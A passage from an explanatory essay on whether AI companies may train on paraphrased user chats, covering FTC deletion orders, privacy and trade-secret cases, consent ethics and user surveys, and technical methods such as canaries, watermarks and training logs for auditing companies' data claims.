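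The agency has also made companies delete models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and, according to the FTC, misled users about its use of face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It had extracted faces from users' photos and used them to develop face recognition technology. In a 2021 settlement, which commissioners from both parties had supported, the company agreed to delete three things:

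- the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts;
- the numerical descriptions of users' faces that it had made without their express consent;
- any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

The numerical descriptions are the closest parallel to paraphrases, because Everalbum derived them from users' files. The company had to delete them even though they weren't photos. The order also covered models it had developed only partly with users' data, which would make it hard to argue that paraphrasing breaks the connection between a model and that data.

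Later settlements followed the same pattern. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon's doorbell camera company, Ring, of letting employees and contractors view customers' private videos and of training algorithms on videos without consent. Ring's terms had mentioned "product improvement and development", but the FTC said the company had buried this in dense legal text. Ring agreed to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. In 2024 the antivirus company Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million. It had told users it would share their browsing data only in anonymous, aggregate form, but the FTC said it sold detailed records that buyers could trace to individuals. Avast also had to delete products and algorithms that its subsidiary had derived from the data. A company that called Dana's paraphrase de-identified would be taking a similar risk.

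All of these cases were settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced a company that contested the case to delete its models. The models were also small and specialized. Ordering a company to delete a general chatbot that cost billions of dollars to build, because a tiny share of its training data came from paraphrased chats, would go much further. The FTC could more easily order the company to delete the paraphrases and stop using them.

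### The lawsuit over reviewed chats

Two days after Cox reported on the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations, two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. No court has tested these allegations.

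OpenAI had already told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see the chats. Constantin adds two details that weaken this reply. Reviewers can see a summary of the chatbot's stored memories about the user, which sometimes indicates where the user may live. OpenAI also acknowledges on its Privacy Filter page that the tool can miss uncommon identifiers. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article came out.

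OpenAI will probably argue that users consented. In a different privacy suit, it argued that the user had accepted its terms and privacy policy, which state that it may disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). That argument is strong if a court looks only at the documents, but weaker if it asks, as in *Calhoun*, what a reasonable user would have understood from everything the company told them. Consent is even harder to establish for children. In October 2026, another proposed class action accused OpenAI of training on young users' chats without valid consent, Law360 reported.

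Paraphrasing would have made the reviewers' work less intrusive by hiding users' own words. But contractors would still have read about people's illnesses and marriages, so the complaint about consent would have remained.

### Health records without names

Two older disputes over de-identified health records show how courts treat people who object to the use of their information even when nobody can tell whose it is.

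Source Informatics, a data company, wanted to collect prescription records from English pharmacists who agreed to take part, learn which drugs each doctor prescribed, and sell this information to drug companies. The records named the doctor, who also had to agree, but not the patient. The Department of Health advised that the plan would breach patients' confidence, and a judge agreed. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics*, reported in 2000, finding that the plan wouldn't trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience. The court reasoned that patients don't own the information on a prescription, so the law protects only their privacy, which the plan didn't threaten.

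This case is the best precedent for a company that trains on truly anonymous rewrites. It doesn't help much with Dana's paraphrase, which could identify her. The court also suggested that European data protection law wouldn't apply to anonymizing data, a view regulators now reject. And the pharmacists had made no promise to leave patients' prescriptions out of the data, whereas a chatbot company with an opt-out setting has promised to leave out the data of users who opt out.

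In the American case *Dinerstein v. Google*, a former patient, Matt Dinerstein, sued Google and the University of Chicago. In 2017 the university had given Google several years of patient records for research on predicting medical events, with names removed but treatment dates and doctors' free-text notes left in. The hospital's privacy notice had promised not to sell medical information without written permission, and the university had received a license to use the models that Google trained.

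The trial judge accepted in 2020 that this exchange might count as a sale, so the hospital might have broken its promise. She dismissed the case anyway because Dinerstein had not plausibly shown that he lost money. She rejected the idea that he was owed a royalty, since patients don't own their records. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that he had no standing to sue. Federal courts require a concrete injury, and the court held that a broken contract isn't one by itself. Dinerstein argued that Google could identify him by combining the records with the location data it held. But he did not allege that Google had done so, and Google's agreement with the university prohibited it.

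A user suing over a paraphrased chat would face the same problem, because the better the paraphrase hides the user, the harder it is to show harm, even if the company plainly broke its promise. Regulators don't have to show that a particular user suffered an injury, and state courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing. A business customer is also in a better position than a patient, because it can point to the commercial value of what it lost.

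### Secrets in other words

That matters for Dana's valve and for a mathematician's unpublished proof, where the value lies in the idea. The reasoning in *Source Informatics* doesn't extend to these cases, because the court was concerned only with patients' privacy. English law also protects confidential ideas, and rewording them is no defense. In *Seager v Copydex* (1967), an inventor described a carpet grip to a company during negotiations that failed. The company later produced a grip based on his idea, honestly believing that its staff had thought of it. The Court of Appeal held it liable for using the idea unconsciously. An AI company could be in a similar position if it received a design in confidence and its model learned the design without any employee noticing.

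Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court would ask whether the valve design is valuable because others don't know it and whether Dana took reasonable steps to keep it secret. It would then ask whether the company used the design without consent although it knew, or had reason to know, that it had a duty to keep the design secret or limit its use.

Paraphrasing changes none of the answers, because the statute protects the information itself, however someone stores or records it, and courts have found that a company can use a secret without copying it exactly. The answers would change only if the paraphrase made the design too vague for anyone to learn from it how the flap works.

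Dana would have trouble showing that she kept her trade secret confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that people who disclose a trade secret to others who have no obligation to protect it lose their right in it. OpenAI's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let the company use what users type to "develop, and improve" its services. If Dana left training on, the company would argue that she agreed to this use and gave her secret away. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York applied similar reasoning to attorney-client privilege in *United States v. Heppner*. He held that the privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use and disclose them.

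If Dana had opted out, she could argue that the company had accepted a duty to limit its use of the design, and that training on a paraphrase broke that duty. A business customer whose contract bars the company from using its content for development has the strongest claim. But it could lose that advantage by opting in to share data, since OpenAI asks customers who opt in not to include "sensitive, confidential, or proprietary information".

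Anyone with a good trade secret claim would still have to prove that the company used the secret. The law allows independent discovery, so a company can answer that its model worked out the same idea from public sources. OpenAI said much the same about its Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge would need the company's records to show otherwise.

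## Would paraphrasing respect what people meant when they agreed?

People often agree to broad terms while thinking of only a narrow use. Dana, for example, wanted help describing a valve. If she left training switched on, a court would probably hold her to the terms she accepted, but the company might still have used her message in a way she never meant to allow.

Whether paraphrasing excuses this depends on why her agreement matters. If asking is meant to protect her from harm, a rewrite that hides her identity well enough could replace it. Rewording changes much less if the choice is hers to make, or if she shared the message only to get help. Even a thorough rewrite doesn't respect someone who has refused. Thorough rewriting and a clear notice are a fair second best for someone who never noticed the setting, unless she wanted to protect an idea.

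### The argument for going ahead

A company that wanted to paraphrase chats without asking anyone again could argue as follows:

1. Privacy matters because exposure harms people. It can cost them a job, money or a friendship.
2. A good rewrite prevents exposure.
3. Better models benefit everyone, including the people whose chats helped to train them.
4. So a company may train on good rewrites without further consent.

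American research rules already work much like this. According to *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, the federal office that protects research subjects doesn't apply its rules to samples or data that researchers have separated from identifying information. Useful medical research depends on that exemption, so the argument deserves a serious answer.

People seem to mind more than exposure, though. Suppose a contractor reads Dana's original message, tells nobody and soon forgets it. Dana loses nothing and never finds out, yet she could reasonably object to a stranger reading it. If the only harm were the distress she would feel if she knew, the company could put things right by hiding the practice better, which would plainly make things worse. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues also reject the harm standard, arguing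 that a model preserves privacy only if it reveals private information "in the right contexts and to the right people".

The company's better reply is that people still mainly need protection from exposure. That is a good reason to train on paraphrases instead of raw chats, but it doesn't justify training without asking people first.

Whether a rewrite prevents exposure depends on how much it removes. A company has a strong argument if it only wants to know which kinds of question its model should practice on, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, because it can remove almost everything about any one person. The argument is weak for Dana's valve, because the company would want its model to learn the design itself.

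The benefits are uneven. Dana gets a slightly better chatbot, while the company gets a better product to sell and a rival manufacturer might get her design. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, a 2026 newsletter post, adds that people who let companies train on their work may be helping to build their own replacements, with no payment beyond cheap access. The company could reply that people who opt out still enjoy models that other people's chats improved, but it exempts its business customers by default, so it can't consistently claim that everyone who benefits owes it data.

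### Refusing a harmless use

Suppose a man borrows his neighbor's car without asking while she is away and returns it clean, with a full tank. She has lost nothing, but she can fairly object, because it was up to her who drove it. On this account, consent is a form of control, and a person may refuse even a use that would never harm them. If people opt out of training and a company trains on paraphrases of their chats anyway, they can fairly object for the same reason, however good the paraphrases are.

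One objection is that people don't control information the way they control cars. If Dana tells a colleague that alarms make her arm lock, the colleague may remember it and handle alarms differently, and Dana can't forbid that. A right to control every effect of one's words would make conversation impossible. But Dana doesn't need such a broad right when a company has offered her a choice, because the company only has to honor her answer. The control account is strongest for people who opted out and harder to apply to those who left the setting alone, because it isn't clear that they chose anything.

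### Blood given for diabetes research

The best-known dispute over a use that people had not agreed to concerned blood samples from the Havasupai, a tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help with the tribe's very high rate of diabetes. Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, describes what followed, relying mainly on an investigation that the tribe and the university jointly commissioned.

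Therese Markow, the geneticist Martin brought in, also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin replied that the tribe would not be interested. From 1990 to 1994 the team took blood from more than 200 people, who understood that the research was about diabetes. More than 100 of them signed a form that gave the purpose as studying "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Most of the later donors heard only about diabetes and gave spoken rather than written consent. Fifteen of the 23 papers and dissertations that used the blood dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or population migration.

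The tribe found out in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student at the university, attended a doctoral student's presentation and asked whether he had permission to use the samples. He had assumed that Markow had obtained it. The tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation, and its members sued. A federal court dismissed the claim about consent, reasoning that the donors had known what giving blood involved, even if the researchers had misled them about its purpose. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members and agreeing to return the samples (Mello and Wolf, 2010, *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*).

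Markow maintained that the form allowed research on any disease or behavioral problem. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* accepts that the form's wording would permit the extra studies but treats a signed form only as evidence of what people agreed to. A clause that lets a chatbot company use chats to "improve" its services is likewise evidence that Dana agreed to something, but weak evidence that she agreed to teach other people about her valve.

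Some samples went to other researchers with identifiers attached, so the case is an imperfect test of de-identification. But better de-identification would not have addressed the tribe's main objections. Its members said that the research on schizophrenia and inbreeding stigmatized them as a group, and that the migration studies contradicted their religious beliefs.

Someone who thinks only harm matters can answer that stigma and religious offense are harms too. Drabiak-Syed argues that the law should recognize such injuries to dignity and to groups. But if being included in research they reject harms people, a company can't prevent that harm by paraphrasing their data, because the data still serves the same purpose. The argument for paraphrasing works only if harm is defined too narrowly to include what the Havasupai objected to.

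Blood has spiritual significance to the Havasupai, and most chats matter far less to people than that. The researchers' assurances were also more specific than anything a chatbot company says about its default settings. So the case shows that a use can wrong someone even if it exposes nothing about them, but not that every unexpected use does.

### Does the use fit the setting?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the same fact can be fine to share in one place and not in another. It describes any flow of information by five features, and a change in any one can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. The table applies these features to Dana.

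| Feature | Dana asks for help | The company trains on a faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | Dana | An unnamed nurse whom some people could recognize |
| Who sends it | Dana | The company |
| Who receives it | The company's chatbot | A new model that anyone can question |
| What kind of information it is | An illness and an unpublished design | The same |
| On what terms it moves | To help her write a description | To improve a product |

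Paraphrasing improves only the first row. Deleting the illness as well would improve the fourth but wouldn't change who receives the design or why.

Nissenbaum also asks whether a new practice serves what the setting is for, because if custom were the only standard, any practice would become acceptable once it had lasted long enough. This test still applies if a company objects that chatbots are too new to have settled customs, or that training on chats is by now one of them. Crisis Text Line, an American text-message counseling helpline, admitted in 2022 that it had shared data from its conversations to help a for-profit company improve customer service software. The helpline said it had anonymized the data, but it ended the arrangement within days of the news reports. People write to a helpline for help in a crisis, and improving customer service software doesn't serve that purpose.

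Conversations also contain other people's secrets. Brown and colleagues imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob texts Charlie about it. Deleting everything Alice wrote doesn't remove her secret, because Bob's message to Charlie repeats it and his question to her about custody reveals it too. Bob can't consent for Alice, so Brown and colleagues argue that everyone who shares a secret would have to agree to its use. They doubt that Bob can give informed consent even for himself, since experts only partly understand what models memorize. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant for the public, though a developer could still adapt a model to one user's private data if nobody else used that copy.

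That conclusion is too strict for a chat about soup, or for a user who understands the risk and wants to contribute. Requiring everyone's agreement would also stop Bob from asking a counselor how to support a friend. The contextual account handles this better, because asking for advice about a friend is normal, while publishing what the friend said is not. Paraphrasing also protects Alice more than Dana. "A friend is getting divorced" describes so many people that it reveals nothing about Alice, and it is enough for a model to learn how to give advice. But paraphrasing does little to protect a secret contained in the work itself. If Buckmaster had allowed training on the drafts he wrote with Alpöge, he would have given away Alpöge's ideas too, even if the company had removed both names.

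### What people say about reuse

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested how the recipient, purpose and safeguards affect whether users find it appropriate for someone to share their chats. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, varying these three features at random. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral.

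The researchers estimated a rating of about 41 for a reference scenario in which the chats went to a hospital to improve people's experience with AI. The user had consented in advance, and the chats had no identifying information. The table shows how the rating changed when one detail was different.

| Change to the scenario | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Nobody told the user about the collection | −4.2 |
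| The user was told but not asked | −0.4, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Identifying information stayed in the chats | −2.0 |
| The chats were not anonymized | −1.4 |
| The purpose was to train future AI models | −0.4, too small to distinguish from zero |

Telling people raised the rating slightly more than anonymizing the chats and removing identifying information combined, but all the safeguards together still left it below neutral. Asking for consent added almost nothing beyond telling people, which fits poorly with the control account. Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference, which fits poorly with Nissenbaum's contextual account. Participants may have skimmed, though, since they rated 30 similar paragraphs with seven changing details each. In another part of the survey, their average willingness to let chatbots use their chat history for more personalized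 answers was 63 out of 100. This fits the contextual account, because the information goes back to the person who supplied it.

A larger survey found less opposition, though its question was different. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 58% were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI, and 30% were very uncomfortable. It also found that 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots do this by default. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, and its published summary doesn't mention de-identification, so the 58% may overstate opposition to training on rewritten chats. The awareness figure is more relevant to consent, because people who don't know about a default can't have agreed to it by leaving it on.

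When people have time to discuss the question, they don't necessarily insist on individual consent. *Discussing Data*, by Nollett, Lugg-Widger and colleagues, reports on 2024 workshops in which 37 members of the British public discussed synthetic versions of health and administrative records. These versions keep a real dataset's layout and the spread of values in each column, so they reveal far less than a paraphrase. Participants still wanted a clear explanation of the purpose, human checks on privacy, and a register of who used the data. Few supported making it freely available. None of their ten recommendations asked for each person's consent. The group was small and its members had volunteered, but the workshops suggest that good oversight can replace some individual choice when little about anyone remains in the data.

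Participants in these studies weren't asked about paraphrasing, so nobody knows how many users would see it as a safeguard and how many as a trick.

### Whose idea is it?

Dana would like nobody to connect her with the illness in her message, but everybody to connect her with the valve. Removing her name hides her link to both. If a model later suggests the silicone flap to an engineer, the engineer can't credit Dana, and the company may no longer be able to find out that the idea was hers. Buckmaster and Mestre, who weren't trying to stay anonymous, had the same concern.

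A company could answer that nobody owns an idea the way they own a car. People absorb ideas from conversations and forget the source, and science mostly rewards whoever publishes first. But researchers have stricter rules for unpublished work. A scientist reviewing a manuscript for a journal may not use its ideas before publication, even in different words. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a proof is using it much as an editor uses a reviewer, and could reasonably expect the same restraint.

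The reviewer's rule suggests delay as a safeguard, which rewording can't provide. A company could keep research drafts out of training for a few years, since much of the damage from a leaked proof comes from someone else publishing it first. The company would have to recognize which chats contain drafts, and the delay wouldn't help someone who meant to keep a design secret permanently.

*The Coding Agent Data Deal* extends the worry from single ideas to ways of working. A coding agent's transcript can include the user's requests, the files the agent read, and the results of its tests. The post argues that companies could use these transcripts to train agents to copy how people solve problems and make decisions, and that nobody can really "anonymize" or "redact" those ways of working. Rewording the requests would preserve the order of attempts and corrections, which is much of what a model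 would learn from.

### Asking, paying and bargaining

An opt-out protects people who know about it and care enough to use it, but the company chooses for everyone else. A prominent notice would help, and Tran and colleagues' results suggest users would value it.

Opting in gives clearer evidence of agreement but yields less data from a narrower range of people. The agreement should cover the original data because, as Whitney and Norman (2024) warn in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, synthetic data can get around consent by separating data from the people it came from. Those people may never discover the use, so they can't complain to a regulator. Whitney and Norman do support synthetic data made from originals that people properly agreed to share.

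With a single switch, users still can't say much about what they accept. Stanford Law School proposed letting DNA donors choose among any research, research on one disease, or nothing beyond the current study. It cited early findings that donors like having options and that options help them understand what they agreed to. A chatbot could similarly let users choose whether to allow training on their own words, on paraphrased chats, only on patterns common to many users, or on nothing. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* reports that in January 2026 Claude Code and Codex offered subscribers only a yes-or-no choice.

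Companies could also pay people for their data. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a data provider paid people who chose to contribute their ChatGPT or Gemini histories, and the researchers received de-identified copies. A one-time fee like this works with de-identification, but royalties don't, because a company that pays people each time their contribution proves useful has to keep a record of who contributed what.

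Payment also doesn't resolve every objection. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports on a survey of artists in which 252 people answered a question about fair compensation for AI training. Only about a third chose a flat fee or a share of revenue. Another 22% wanted no payment but also no commercial use, and 20% would have donated their work. Disclosure had much broader support, with 81% saying that companies should have to reveal in detail which art they train on.

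An individual has almost no bargaining power because a model barely changes without her chats, though groups have more. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* suggests that users could pool their transcripts and sell them, or form a cooperative that buys access on business terms. A group can also make decisions about secrets its members share, as the Havasupai's council did when it banished the university. But ChatGPT's users have no such council, and Whitney and Norman note that critics dismiss some public involvement schemes as "participation-washing" because the company still makes the decisions.

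Existing organizations are better placed to bargain. Hospitals and universities that buy chatbot accounts already get terms that rule out training by default. A nurses' union could ask for the same terms for its members' personal accounts, in a contract that names paraphrases and summaries. Dana would then be protected without having to find the setting, and she could still choose to share her chats.

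## How could a company's claim about paraphrased data be audited?

A contract that rules out paraphrases protects Dana only if someone can find out whether the company follows it. Outsiders can sometimes show that a company trained on data it had promised to leave out, but they can rarely confirm that it kept the promise, because that requires the company's records and a way to check that they are genuine.

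Suppose a company announces that it trains only on rewritten chats from users who allow it, and that nobody can get private details out of the result. The claim has five parts, and any of them could be false while the rest are true:

- Chats from users who opted out never enter the process.
- The company rewrites every other chat before training on it.
- The rewrites contain nothing that identifies a user or gives away a secret.
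- The company deletes the originals, or keeps them where nobody who builds models can reach them.
- The finished model doesn't reveal what users wrote.

### Markers that survive rewording

An outsider who only has access to the chatbot can plant a marker, called a canary, in a chat and look for it in a later model. Most canaries are odd strings that paraphrasing would destroy, so a test of paraphrased data needs a canary that is part of the text's meaning.

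In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dessert called Heritage Pie, which comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. They had a language model write many different documents about it. After training, they compared the model's loss on the planted facts with its loss on 1,000 versions that named other countries and ingredients. For a small model trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, 256 documents, less than 0.1% of the data, were enough for a statistically significant result.

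They also trained OLMo-7B, a finished model, on another 100 million tokens that included 1,000 documents about the pie. Its loss on the planted facts was 5.4 standard deviations below the average for the alternatives, and still 4.6 below after further training on trivia questions. When they asked the model about the pie, it gave the planted answers 76.5% of the time, so a tester wouldn't need to see the model's probabilities.

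Varied wording weakened this marker a little, but this effect shrank as the number of documents grew. A rewriter that replaces rare details would be a bigger obstacle to auditing. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 turned an invented medicine into a real one, and it could likewise turn Heritage Pie into apple pie. The company would then have used the chat without leaving this trace.

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, put the marker in the wording instead. A language model rewrites each document several times, and each time a different secret key steers it slightly toward certain words. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others. The published version should be more predictable than the unpublished ones to a model that trained on it, even though they all mean the same thing. The researchers continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 6.7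 billion tokens that included four sets of test questions. Each set appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the text. They detected all four, and the probability of getting such a result by chance ranged from about 7 in 10,000 to 7 in a million.

Their test needs the model's probabilities, and Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, found that it can raise more false alarms than its stated rate. Huang and colleagues' own method needs only the text the model writes. They edit a dataset so that 250 secretly chosen pairs of words appear together more often than usual, then have the trained model write 20,000 texts and count the pairs. The method worked in 58 of 60 fine-tuning runs. However, they tested it only against light changes, such as swapping some words for synonyms.

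A full paraphrase would probably erase both wording markers, so if a company says it rewrites everything, finding one in its model would show that original text reached training. A tester could put wording markers and invented facts in the same chats. If only the invented facts turned up in the model, the most likely explanation would be that the company had trained on a paraphrase.

### One hundred pairs and a coin

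A tester also has to say how likely the result would be if the company had kept its promise. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership inference can't provide that probability for a commercial model, because outsiders can't retrain it without the disputed text. The tester can solve this problem by choosing the text at random. If she randomly picks one of 1,000 serial numbers and plants it, a model that never saw it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it as the most probable of the 1,000. This probability comes from her random choice, so she doesn't need to know anything about the company's data.

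An auditor could apply the same idea to invented facts in four steps:

1. The auditor invents 100 things, such as a pump part called the Orrin clip, and writes two plausible facts about each. The Orrin clip is made of brass, or it is made of nylon.
2. For each pair, a coin decides which fact to plant. The auditor works the chosen facts into chats on many accounts with training switched off, and leaves a sealed list of the coin tosses with a third party.
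3. When the company releases a new model, the auditor asks which fact in each pair is true, from a fresh account with web search and memory switched off.
4. The auditor counts how often the model picks the planted fact.

If the company left the chats out, the model can't know how the coins fell. The number of matches then behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The chance of at least 65 matches is

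P(X ≥ 65) = [C(100, 65) + C(100, 66) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2^100 ≈ 0.002,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 100. So 65 matches would be strong evidence that the chats reached training, either word for word or as paraphrases.

The calculation holds even if one fact in a pair is more plausible than the other. A model might favor nylon for any clip, but the coin still had an even chance of picking nylon. Lopsided pairs only make some questions uninformative, because the model gives the same answer whatever it was trained on. A leak would ruin the test, however. If an assistant mentioned the clip on a public forum, the model could have learned about it there. An auditor who tests many models also has to account for the higher chance of at least one false alarm, which is about 2% for twelve tests at this threshold.

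### Why finding nothing proves little

The test can easily miss a broken promise. If training on the chats led the model to pick the planted fact 60% of the time, it would reach 65 matches in only about 18% of tests. At 70%, it would do so in about 88%. An auditor with 1,000 pairs could set an equally strict threshold at 546 matches and would detect the 60% preference almost every time.

Using more pairs requires more chats, though. Cui and colleagues needed hundreds of documents about one pie in a fairly small training set. At 256 chats per fact, 100 facts would take 25,600 chats, which the company might discard as spam. It might also train on only a small sample of chats, or use them only as prompts. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that whether early or late canaries leave the stronger trace depends on the training settings, which an outsider can't see.

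An auditor can make a null result more informative by planting another 100 pairs in accounts that allow training. If the model matches 90 of those and 51 of the opted-out pairs, the company probably excluded the opted-out chats from training. If it matches about 50 of each, the test couldn't have detected anything. Even the first result applies only to the planted accounts and the one model tested.

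Rewriting also hides data from tests that use the original wording, as in Ertan and colleagues' experiments. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the AUC of a loss test fell from 1.00 to 0.54 when GPT-4o rewrote the training articles in a lyrical style. Their remedy is to try 23 writing styles, pick the one that best separates the owner's texts from comparison texts, and run the test on the owner's texts rewritten in that style. This consistently strengthened detection. Because the search picks the style with the greatest separation, a careful tester would confirm the result on texts that played no part in the search.

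### When no fact gets through

A chat can influence a model without teaching it a fact, for instance if the company uses the chat only to learn which answers people like. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) describes a test for this, designed at Google. The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker, asks for an odd flourish such as a run of emoji whenever the marker appears, and gives those answers good ratings. If the company trains on the documents along with the ratings, the later model should be slightly more likely to use the flourish when the marker appears.

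When planted examples made up 1% of the training set, the test caught 67% of the models that had trained on the documents and wrongly flagged 10% of those that hadn't. Chen and colleagues think a determined auditor could plant enough examples to reach 1%, because such training sets often hold only tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. False alarms are a more serious problem, because if one company in 20 broke its promise, only about a quarter of the flagged companies would be guilty. The experiments also didn't include a rewriting step, and a rewriter would probably drop the emoji.

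Someone who owns thousands of records can check a model's output for traits of the whole collection. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, imagine an online clinic whose patient conversations another company paraphrases and trains on. Their test has the suspect model write freely, then compares the meaning and vocabulary of that text with the clinic's records. It still worked after paraphrasing. Some of the matching words, such as "ChatDoctor", look like leftovers from the collection's format, so a more thorough rewrite might have hidden more. The researchers warn that the same fingerprints could help an attacker extract private data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a way to pick out suspicious documents in a collection while limiting errors. These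 methods could help a hospital check a supplier, but they probably wouldn't help Dana, who has only one message.

Auditors can also plant fake secrets to test whether the original text stays private. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts sent to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The campaign exposed a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, disconnected three of them. If someone tries a fake password, a person or program has almost certainly read the original text, since a sensible rewriter would have removed the password. The tester learns little if nobody tries it.

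### What an auditor could check inside the company

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) points out that model providers control much of the evidence for their own privacy claims. An auditor with access to that evidence could check far more than an outsider could. The auditor could start with a lineage record, a log that lists each rewrite with its source chat, the user's training setting at the time, the program that made it, and the training runs that used it.

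With that log, an auditor could pick 1,000 opted-out chats at random and check whether any training set contains text derived from them. The auditor could also look for chats that were used in training without being paraphrased. The same method could test OpenAI's statement that nothing Buckmaster typed in the preceding two months could have affected its model.

But the log links each rewrite to a person. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the rewrites would therefore remain personal data for the company while it kept the log. If the company destroyed the log to protect its users' identities, it could no longer show that it had respected their choices. It could avoid this by checking users' settings before removing the link, as long as someone outside its control could verify that it had done so.

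An auditor could draw a random sample of the rewrites and have AI agents try to identify the writers. At the one to four dollars per person that Lermen and colleagues paid, 10,000 attempts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If the agents identify no one from n rewrites, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 10,000 rewrites that is 0.03%, or 30,000 identifiable texts in a set of 100 million. The auditor should also sample more heavily from chats about rare illnesses or jobs, where failures are more likely.

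An auditor often can't tell from a text what is secret, but could test for leaked secrets by adding 1,000 invented designs like Dana's valve to the rewriter's input and counting how many an engineer could rebuild from the output.

The clearest way to learn what the chats taught a model is to train a second model without them and ask both the same questions. If only the model trained on the rewrites can describe a planted design, it learned the design from them. Training a second commercial model from scratch would cost too much, but companies tend to use chats late in training, so they could start from a copy saved before that stage and repeat only the rest. Planting invented records in the real training run is cheaper still, and *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends it because the results then describe the model that people will use. A coin toss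 can again decide which records go in, and the ones left out serve as the comparison.

Deletion is the hardest part to check because nobody can prove that no other copy of a file exists. A company could encrypt each user's chats with a separate key and have a witness watch it destroy the keys, which would make the chats and any encrypted backups unreadable. Proving that a model has lost what it learned from the chats is harder than proving that the chats are gone. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that companies can forge training histories by reordering the data.

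### Checking the training run

A dishonest company could keep a perfect lineage record and train on other data, so the auditor also needs to know that the model was trained on the recorded data.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed an early way to check a company's claims about its training data. The company gives a trusted auditor its training data in order, its code, and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor retrains a few stretches to see whether they lead from one copy to the next. The auditor checks the other stretches with less computing, using the fact that a model fits a text best just after training on it. The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computing used in the original training. But the researchers concede that checks using so little computing are nearly certain to miss a change to only a few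 records, and a single user who opted out may account for only a few.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that writes a signed log during training, with a fingerprint of the data and the model at every step. The software occasionally reruns a step to confirm that the log is accurate. Training a model with two billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long with this method. Others can use the log to check whether a given text went into training, although the full set of checks requires access to the training data. The method also relies on the company being unable to tamper with the signing software, which runs on the company's own machines.

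Such a log would help Dana only alongside a lineage record that links each paraphrase to its original. The log stores fingerprints of exact text, and a paraphrase has a different fingerprint from the original, so a company could truthfully certify that her message never entered training while training on a faithful rewording of it.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could keep users' chats confidential during an audit. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trainer proved that at most 5% of its examples carried a medical label. The auditor checked the proof in less than 0.2 seconds without seeing any examples. A company could prove in the same way that no example carried an "opted out" label, but this would not show that it had labeled the chats honestly.

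Proving the whole of a large training run this way takes too much computation, so *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves claims only about the finished model. The company first commits to a particular model, and the auditor then chooses the test questions, so the company can't adjust the model to pass. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. An auditor might use this method to run the paired-fact test on an unreleased model, such as the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

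A company could still cheat on tests of a public chatbot if it recognized the auditor's questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a way to address this in fairness audits. The company answers a large set of questions that both sides have agreed on, and the auditor retrieves some of the answers through a protocol that hides its selection from the company.

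### Hardware that shows which code ran

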